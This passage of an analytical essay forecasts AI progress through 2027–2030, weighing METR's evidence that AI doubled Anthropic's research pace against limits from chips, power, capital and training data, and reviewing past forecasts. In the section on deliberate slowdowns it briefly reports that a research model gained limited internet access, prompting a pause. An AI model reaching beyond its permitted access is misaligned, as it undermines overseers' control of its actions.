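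METR itself raises the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 25% faster, the acceleration would shrink from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.5. This would weaken the case that AI had transformed the company's research, but it would matter less to a forecast for 2027, which depends on how fast models are improving now and whether that pace will last.

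The index also consists mostly of tasks that are easy to grade, and nobody knows whether AI's progress on messier work has sped up as much. In Wu's model, AI can get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. Agents' uneven success on OpenAI's everyday research tasks suggests this is a real danger. METR points out that benchmarks can also understate progress. AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

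According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes similar doubts from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. Between them, they criticised the lack of published evidence and noted that Anthropic's spending on computing seemed to be growing even faster than its models' abilities.

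This partly conflicts with METR's account. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a developer also pays for experiments, staff, data and running its own agents. Running agents is both a growing expense and a way for AI to speed up research, so one analysis could attribute to spending some of the same gain that the other attributes to AI. As Naam says, the economists' analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. If most of it came from spending, Anthropic can keep up the pace only as long as its budget keeps growing quickly.

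A change in how developers build models could also have steepened the trend. Epoch AI found that its capability index, which covers many companies, is best fitted by two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. An acceleration across the industry could therefore come from a better method without any AI doing research. The first reasoning models appeared a year before Anthropic's line became steeper, so they are a better explanation of the general trend than of the change in October 2025.

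The obvious test is whether another developer's models also began improving faster at the same time. OpenAI's research reports give success rates on its researchers' tasks, which are not on the same scale as Anthropic's index. The monthly figures OpenAI published in September cover only January to July 2026, so they can show that agents became more useful during the year, but not whether OpenAI's models are improving faster than they did in 2024. METR's finding of a doubling therefore still covers only Anthropic.

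### Staff estimates and lines of code

Anthropic's employees reported a twelvefold gain in October's Slack polls, which is much larger than the effect METR found. Greenblatt's formula shows what various estimates would imply if each accurately measured how much faster the staff worked.

| Estimate | Staff speed compared with no AI | Implied pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own guess, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.2 |
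| Kwa's central estimate from code output, July 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's staff survey on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Slack polls on the best internal model, October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 |

The twelvefold figure would make overall progress almost three times as fast, which is at the top of METR's range. The comparison is rough because the formula's baseline is a world without AI, while METR's is a period when AI already helped a little. Even so, the poll figures are probably too high.

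People may also be answering different questions. An employee might mean that last week's work would have taken 12 weeks without AI, even though nobody would have attempted much of it without AI. Greenblatt's measure is how much faster everyone would have to do all their work, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing AI. This figure is usually much smaller.

METR (2026) found a similar difference when it surveyed engineers and researchers in the spring. The median respondent said AI made work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in earlier research had misjudged the effect. Outside experts had also been wrong about METR's 2025 trial, which found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces their forecasts,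 in which economists expected tasks to take 39% less time and machine-learning specialists 38% less.

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by using the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, the researcher would be 2.8 times (the square root of 8) as productive under the Cobb–Douglas formula.

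This result, that researchers' total output is close to three times what it was, hardly changes under different assumptions about how well extra code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must be coding at least 23 times as fast, which leaves them much more time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they will code nearly all day and need to code only four times as fast to produce the same amount.

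The count of lines is the weak point, because AI may use more code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after a correction near the middle of that range and an allowance for AI helping less with important code. People also use AI to write programs they would not have bothered with before, such as one that draws a diagram of a project, and they may spend too much time coding because it has become more fun.

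Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with it. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", but it is still useful evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck. If extra code had been worthless without more of everything else, sensible researchers who used to spend half their time coding would at most have doubled their output of code. Instead, they either found uses for much more code or wrote a lot that they didn't need.

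In April, before either METR's report or Kwa's analysis, Greenblatt thought a fourfold gain was very unlikely and said that believing in one would radically shorten his forecasts. The surveys alone did not persuade him, but after the November report he said he had been seriously wrong about how much progress would speed up this year. He now says the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely.

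### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a speed-up of this size. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

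In its August risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached this point. Benzinga reported that the company was less confident than before because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. METR analysed the company's private numbers and found a speed-up of 1.97. Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, after reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra said the company appeared to have crossed it already.

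On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement therefore does not confirm that AI has already doubled the pace. METR's central figures put AI's effect on the pace since October 2025 at about 1.7 times, which the available data can't distinguish from a doubling.

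A threshold defined this way can also come late because it includes only AI's contribution to the pace of research. Kwa estimates that the computing power available for research is tripling every year, which by itself makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. If computing power grew eightfold while AI's help doubled the pace, research would be about five times as fast when the company reached its threshold.

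Anthropic said in its November filing that it was evaluating the implications, but it did not say what it would do in response. McCandlish had promised a separate report with the company's own analysis of its pace and new steps to strengthen safety and security.

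## Whether the growth in chips, money and power can continue

Kwa estimates that computing power for AI research now triples every year. That can't continue unless somebody makes, houses, powers and pays for the chips. Anyone who extends METR's trend line to 2028 or 2030 assumes that these inputs will keep growing or that better methods will make up for a slowdown. Most of the public data on these inputs comes from Epoch AI, which estimates chip sales from financial reports and tracks data centres with satellite images and permits.

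The dates in this table assume that each input keeps growing at its recent rate until it reaches its limit.

| Input | Recent growth a year | Likely limit | When it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used by OpenAI and Anthropic | about 4-fold | Their share of the world's supply | about 2029 |
| Electricity at the largest site | 2.3-fold | Power supply and construction time | 2028 to 2030 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | What customers and lenders will pay | 2028 or 2029 |
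| Text used in training | 2.7-fold | Public text written by people | before 2030 |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3- to 4-fold | Computing power for experiments | unknown |

### Chips

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may still be slowing, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. By July 2026, Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

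Part of the leading developers' growth in computing power has come from taking a larger share of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At that point, OpenAI and Anthropic together still used only 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, to models for other fields such as biology, and to the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

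OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the world's computing capacity only until they hold most of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts recent growth in that capacity at 2.6-fold a year. If the two companies keep growing fourfold a year, their combined share will rise from 20% at the start of 2026 to 80% in a little over three years, around the spring of 2029. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry. In May, when Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to keep tripling each year, it calculated that reaching 80% would take nearly five years. The companies will reach their limit sooner if Google, Meta and others also want a larger share.

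The industry can't easily respond by making many more chips. A new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, so one planned now would not add to supply until about 2031. The article also predicts that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power will add about a year to the time its next expansion takes, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. This slowdown has not appeared so far. The article assumed that OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing 2.2-fold a year by value, but OpenAI's yearly spending on computing is now growing threefold.

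Developers can still get AI chips, but scarcity has made them more expensive. Todd notes that the cost of renting AI chips usually falls by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for the text AI models produce is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

The capacity to run agents has grown 4.6 times in a year, faster than raw computing power, largely because newer chips are better suited to the work. Epoch AI expects this pace to slow, but its *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could at once run 33 million to 171 million agents based on leading models. A shortage of chips is therefore more likely to slow the arrival of better agents than to prevent people from using the ones they have.

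### From chip sales to training runs

Chip sales are only an indirect measure of the computing power used to train AI models. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, because companies need months to install the chips they buy. Developers also use their chips for more than training. Epoch AI has estimated that training, experiments and serving customers each take roughly a third of the electricity that AI uses.

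The computation used for training can also grow faster than chip sales for years, because a single run can take a larger share of the world's installed capacity. A leading training run used only about 2.5% of that capacity in 2025, according to *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as chip sales are growing now.

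Some of that growth came from training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has risen 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because by then a rival who started later with better chips and methods could produce a better model. At that rate, runs would reach nine months around 2027. If training time then stopped growing, growth in computation would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. But *AI in 2030* cites reports that leading runs had already settled at about two months. If that is right, developers have been doing without this source of growth for some time, and the nine-month limit will not cause a new slowdown.

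### Electricity and data centres

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how much power, chips, data and signal delays between chips could limit AI training. It found that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first. Such a run would be about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's and would need about 6 gigawatts. The largest publicly known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year from there, they will reach 2 × 10^29 operations during 2029.

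The largest AI data center is Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its capacity at about 1,037 megawatts in November, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it would reach about 3.6 gigawatts by spring 2028 and 6 gigawatts around the end of that year.

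Companies are not yet building at that rate. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks for spring 2028, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts. That would mean the power of the largest site doubles every 16 months, reaching 6 gigawatts around the start of 2030. Companies can build a data centre in under two years, so they still have a little time to add sites for 2028.

Computing power at a single site shows a similar pause. In June, Epoch AI projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would set a record in July 2026, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and that the record would stand until October 2027. It also expected three other sites to reach about a million during the autumn of 2026, so companies were adding more sites of similar size. Google has already trained a model across several data centres. If developers can do this with much larger models, the size of the biggest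 campus will matter less than the total power a company can find. Companies that can't get enough power from the grid can also build their own gas or solar plants. This costs more, but it means a grid shortage would probably delay training runs rather than stop them.

### Capital

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Industry-wide investment in chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI expected the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would need to draw on reserves or borrow to keep expanding.

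Lenders have so far been willing to finance this growth. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme, although its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors then committed nearly $50 billion in loans. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the loan, and the chips serve as collateral. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt Broadcom backs but wanted 8.5% on the debt it doesn't, which is also repaid last.

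Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2027 but, given Anthropic's own accounts, doubtful for 2029. Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026), citing the company's filing, reports that quarterly revenue grew 47% to $17 billion, after growing about 144% the quarter before. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes.

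The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet them only by growing much larger. Revenue growth of 47% a quarter comes to about 4.7-fold a year, slightly more than the fourfold growth in the company's spending on computing. If revenue growth slows much further while spending growth doesn't, Anthropic will depend more on lenders each year.

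Spending cannot keep growing fourfold a year for long. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $40 billion a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $2.6 trillion by late 2029, more than twice what the whole industry invested in 2026. Epoch AI similarly concludes that the industry could sustain its recent pace of growth only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

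Computing power would keep growing even if spending on chips stopped growing. If spending stayed at today's rate and each year's chips offered 30% more computing power for the money, the world's total computing power would grow about 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second.

### Training data

The amount of text used to train language models has grown 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that people have written between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens of public text, and expects that developers will use all of it before 2030 if current trends continue. Images, video and audio might increase the supply tenfold, though nobody knows how much they would improve an agent's work.

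Developers can extend the supply of training text with reinforcement learning, which turns a model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers into training material. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is estimated to have turned tens of millions of tokens of such problems into trillions of tokens of training text for its R1 model. A shortage of human-written text would therefore do the least harm in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, and more in choosing research directions or running a business, where agents are already weakest.

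*Slowdown After 2028*, a more pessimistic essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this kind of training may mostly bring out abilities a model already acquired from human text. If so, further progress could take decades unless AI reaches some crucial level by about 2030, because text would run out just as training computation began to grow three to four times more slowly. AI's mathematical results in 2026 count against the claim about training, since no text contained proofs of those open problems. They are weaker evidence about work that a program can't check.

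### How much slower progress would be

A slowdown in chips causes a smaller slowdown in AI if training methods keep improving. Suppose that progress follows the product of computing power and the efficiency of training methods, so that each doubling of this product improves models by the same amount. Suppose also that efficiency triples every year. With computing power growing sixfold, the product grows 18-fold a year. With 2.5-fold growth, it grows 7.5-fold. The new pace as a share of the old one is

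log(2.5 × 3) / log(6 × 3) = log 7.5 / log 18 ≈ 0.70

Progress is about 30% slower, and a forecast of 20 months becomes one of almost 29.

This 30% should not be applied to current forecasts, because the trend they extend already includes the slowdown in chip sales. Growth in those sales fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold two years ago, and METR's time horizon has risen faster since then. The slowdown had so little effect partly because the leading developers' own computing power kept growing about fourfold. Those developers will face their own slowdown around 2029, when growth in their computing power falls to the industry's rate or, if investment stops rising, below it.

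| Fall in yearly growth of computing power | Slowdown if efficiency still triples | Slowdown if efficiency only doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold to 2.5-fold | 30% | 44% |
| 4-fold to 2.5-fold | 19% | 35% |
| 4-fold to 1.6-fold | 37% | 53% |

The last column matters because better methods may also depend on chips. Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that the most useful new methods have let developers use more computing power, and cites some evidence that researchers need growing computing power to discover such methods. A researcher who asks an agent to try ten ideas at once needs enough chips for ten experiments. If chips become scarce, using them for experiments leaves fewer to serve customers.

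AI might instead find better methods fast enough to offset slower growth in computing power. If that growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, efficiency would have to rise 4.8-fold a year instead of threefold, which means finding improvements about 43% faster. By the formula Greenblatt uses for the pace of research, staff would have to work about 1.9 times as fast if the computing power for experiments stayed the same. That is plausible, because METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training computation. If investment froze and computing power grew only 1.6-fold a year, staff would have to work about three times as fast.

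METR measured Anthropic's progress while the company's spending on computing was quadrupling, so its researchers were not working with scarce chips. METR's evidence therefore shows that AI can add to the effect of growing computing power, but not how well AI could replace that growth. Epoch AI acknowledges that rapid automation of AI research could make progress faster than it projects.

None of these limits is likely to slow progress much before 2028. Forecasts for 2027 and early 2028 therefore depend mostly on whether agents keep getting better at research. Anyone forecasting a date in the 2030s has much more reason to allow for slower growth in chips and money.

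### Slowing down on purpose

Companies or governments could also slow AI development long before a shortage of chips does. Many of the forecasts with the shortest timelines, including those by Christiano and by Lifland and colleagues, assume that neither will.

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, but nothing public since then suggests that Anthropic has slowed. The company finished training another model in September or October and released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. METR found that the faster pace was continuing in data through late October. If one company slows down alone, its rivals can catch up or pull ahead, so such a call will probably change the pace only if it leads to an agreement or a law.

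In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, those 11 days are a tenth of a doubling. The pause would have moved a forecast for 2028 by less than two weeks.

A partial pause may set a company back even less. Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules..." (August 2026) that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra-class models earlier that month had hardly changed the total computing it used for reinforcement learning.

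The rules OpenAI introduced afterwards could have a larger effect than the pauses. The company now trains its leading models without live internet access. It also has two safety reviews, one before staff use a model and one before its release. If each review took a month, new models would reach the public two months later, even if research inside the company continued at the same speed.

A long pause in AI training would push back forecast dates by less than the length of the pause, because chip factories would keep working. If all training stopped for six months, the world's computing capacity would still grow about 1.6-fold at its recent rate. Developers could use the extra chips as soon as they resumed training.

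Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a more lasting measure on 30 November. The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026) explains that developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. If developers reached two such limits between a 40-hour horizon and a 2,000-hour one, and needed six months at each to show adequate safeguards, the fast projection would move from mid-2028 to mid-2029.

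But limits on AI that surpasses human ability might not delay independent operation, because an agent could run the accounting firm's software department with only the ability of a good human team. The proposal would matter much more to forecasts of superintelligence.

The suggested measure also tracks independence poorly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. An agent can become much better at long tasks through reinforcement learning without predicting text any better. In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity could slow the growth of models' general knowledge while developers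 put more effort into the training that makes agents independent.

Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI. To enforce any such limit, developers would have to report scores for unreleased models, so outsiders would also learn of progress sooner.

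## How earlier forecasts turned out

We can't check forecasts for 2028 yet, but many of the dates people have predicted for AI advances since the 1950s have passed. In the famous failures, people expected advances too early. Since about 2021, forecasters have more often expected models to reach a given test score later than they actually did.

### Forecasts that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted with Allen Newell that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but as of 2026 they still can't.

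In November 2016, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have now passed. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and that they used AI every day. Hinton told the paper that he had been speaking only about analysing images and had been wrong about the timing. Radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, so a program that read scans perfectly would do only part of their job.

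Developers make the same kind of mistake about their own products. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He has since said this happened at Anthropic but not everywhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, calls the prediction "clearly wrong", although he usually sides with people who expect fast progress.

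### Self-driving cars

Driverless taxis are the clearest example of independent operation that the public can watch, and the best-known case of missed forecasts. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in ride services by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding the company building the self-driving system. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

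Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, drove a blind man through Austin with no one else in the car in October 2015. The public couldn't hail a driverless Waymo until five years later, and then only in the suburbs of Phoenix. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, almost twelve years after Brin's five-year forecast.

Waymo's paid rides have since grown from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week in April 2025. Fortune's "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026) puts the figure at more than half a million. It also reports Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

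The same article describes how the cars can still fail in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered an area closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

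The cars are not fully independent either. In unclear situations, a car can send a question to a remote employee, who answers it but doesn't steer. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco, and so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that some blocked junctions while waiting for a reply.

People who doubt that independent AI is near can point to self-driving cars, which impressed people in demonstrations but then took a decade to become dependable. The cars have also spread slowly. Waymo provides half a million trips a week, roughly 0.2% of the 270 million or so, including deliveries, that Uber's customers took each week in late 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay to safety, since developers cannot let cars learn by crashing.

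Those who expect faster progress can answer that driverless taxis did arrive, and that the doubters also got the timing wrong. In October 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek published an article titled "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". Less than two years later anybody in San Francisco could hail a driverless taxi. An agent that writes software can also practise on copies of a program, where a crash does almost no harm.

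Both readings are fair, but they apply to different jobs. The accounting firm can let an agent fail twenty times on a copy of its database, so dependable agents should arrive sooner there than dependable self-driving cars did. The same agent working on live payroll is more like a car in traffic, because its mistakes have real consequences. Waymo's crash record and its freeway pause also show that a system can be safer than people on average and still need help in unusual situations.

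### Forecasts that came too late

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. He published the first results a year later.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
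| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach 52% in 2025, but models came close to that score in 2022. Steinhardt had thought even the forecast pace was surprisingly fast when he first saw it. However, progress was slower than expected on a reliability test that used altered images.

Specialists made similar mistakes. In early 2022 Paul Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, gave it more than 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

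Forecasts in large surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction. In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date had barely changed by 2022, when it was 2060, but in 2023 it was 2047. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so it probably changed researchers' forecasts more than the previous six years of steady progress did.

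Researchers in the 2016 survey also expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. ChatGPT could write a passable essay in 2022, four years earlier than they expected. Only a few driverless trucks were on the road in 2025, so the truck forecast was perhaps too optimistic.

Even extrapolating a past trend has produced dates that were too late. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (2025), a talk at an MIT research centre, used METR's seven-month doubling time to predict that in early 2027 a model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a full day. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026.

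Ajeya Cotra set her forecast too low even though she knew the trend might have become steeper. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. It solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four of them reliably. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

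METR's November update put the best public agents at about 40 hours. So far, Cotra's first forecast is closer, at 0.7 doublings below that figure, than the later correction, at 1.3 doublings above it. The correction may yet look better, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and the developers' internal models are probably ahead of the public ones.

Mowshowitz notes that the doubling of Anthropic's pace was another surprise, both to METR's own team and to Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of at most 1.3 times in 2026.

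Dwarkesh Patel made his AI timeline much shorter in 2026. He once gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to the show notes of the Limitless Podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He describes how quickly AI advanced in mathematics: models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 won Olympiad gold in 2025, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

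Patel then argues that AI research suits such models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts, but a developer mostly wants to know whether a training method works, which a model can find out by persistent trial and error. Toby Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions. Patel replies that it solved a Millennium problem without that ability. This is a good answer for research made up of many small improvements, but the agents in the Princeton experiment were persistent and still dropped their best ideas.

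### The *AI 2027* scenario against events

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, gives a month-by-month scenario with numbers, whereas most forecasts give a single date. Its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence about a year later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) are self-assessments by the AI 2027 authors. *AI 2027 tracker* (2026) summarises a separate score of 53 predictions, kept by an independent author in Hamburg. The table combines their findings with figures from late 2026.

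| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on Epoch AI's index, perhaps more |
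| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Leading company secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff by mid-2026 | Not yet |
| A model finds serious software flaws by itself in early 2027 | Claude Mythos Preview, about a year early |
| Leading company earns $55 billion a year in 2026 | $68 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate |
| Leading company worth $2.5 trillion in 2026 | Anthropic planned to sell shares at $1.4 trillion |
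| 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 | Perhaps two working days |

The last outcome is an estimate that starts from the four hours in Naam's version of METR's chart for April 2026 and adds seven months of growth, doubling every 3.6 months, to reach 15 hours. The scenario's pace called for about 120 hours, which would take three more doublings. That puts AI about 11 months behind the scenario on the measure closest to independent operation. The shortfall is much larger in Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI.

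The scenario did better on the speed of research. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would make training methods improve 1.9 times as fast. METR's findings imply that AI has made overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which Lifland and colleagues consider five months ahead of the scenario. Overall progress also includes gains from larger training runs, which AI does not speed up. If those gains normally account for a third of progress, which is Greenblatt's figure, training methods must be improving about 2.05 times as fast, more than the scenario's 1.9.

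By this estimate, the acceleration came early, but the long time horizons expected to accompany it are late. Agents that need frequent help apparently speed up research more than the scenario assumed. According to the tracker, something similar happened with hacking, where the danger arrived before most of the general abilities.

The overall grade depends on the method. In February the authors found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace when they averaged categories such as benchmarks and revenue. Averaging individual predictions instead gave 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown nearly on schedule. In August, after removing old predictions, they estimated 70% to 90%.

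Lifland never expected the AI 2027 scenario to come true on schedule. When it was published, his median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario put it in March 2027. AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025, and news reports then described a delay in terms that the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls substantially wrong.

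In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. By August Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027, about two years earlier than his median at the start of the year. Lifland's August median was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take until at least October 2070. By November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. He and his colleagues deserve credit for publishing every change. But a single assessment of one company can move a date by about three years, so the date was never very firm.

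### What a score can't settle

Forecasters get few independent tests, and one outcome cannot settle which of two forecasters reasons better. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as exactly 50%, an explosion before 2029 would favour his forecast over Erdil's by a factor of 2.5 (0.5 ÷ 0.2), while the absence of one would favour Erdil's by a factor of only 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5).

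The revisions of November 2026 aren't independent tests either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the people raising the alarm belong to a small community.

Vague forecasts can't be scored. In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Models have improved greatly since, but they still make the unpredictable errors he complained about, so both his supporters and his critics can say they were right. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to fix a vague forecast by turning Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" into a testable claim, which it gives a 6% chance.

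Detailed forecasts have the opposite problem. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his coauthors tried to describe the most likely outcome on the main points, then added details they knew were improbable. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of getting all ten right, so a few wrong details tell us little.

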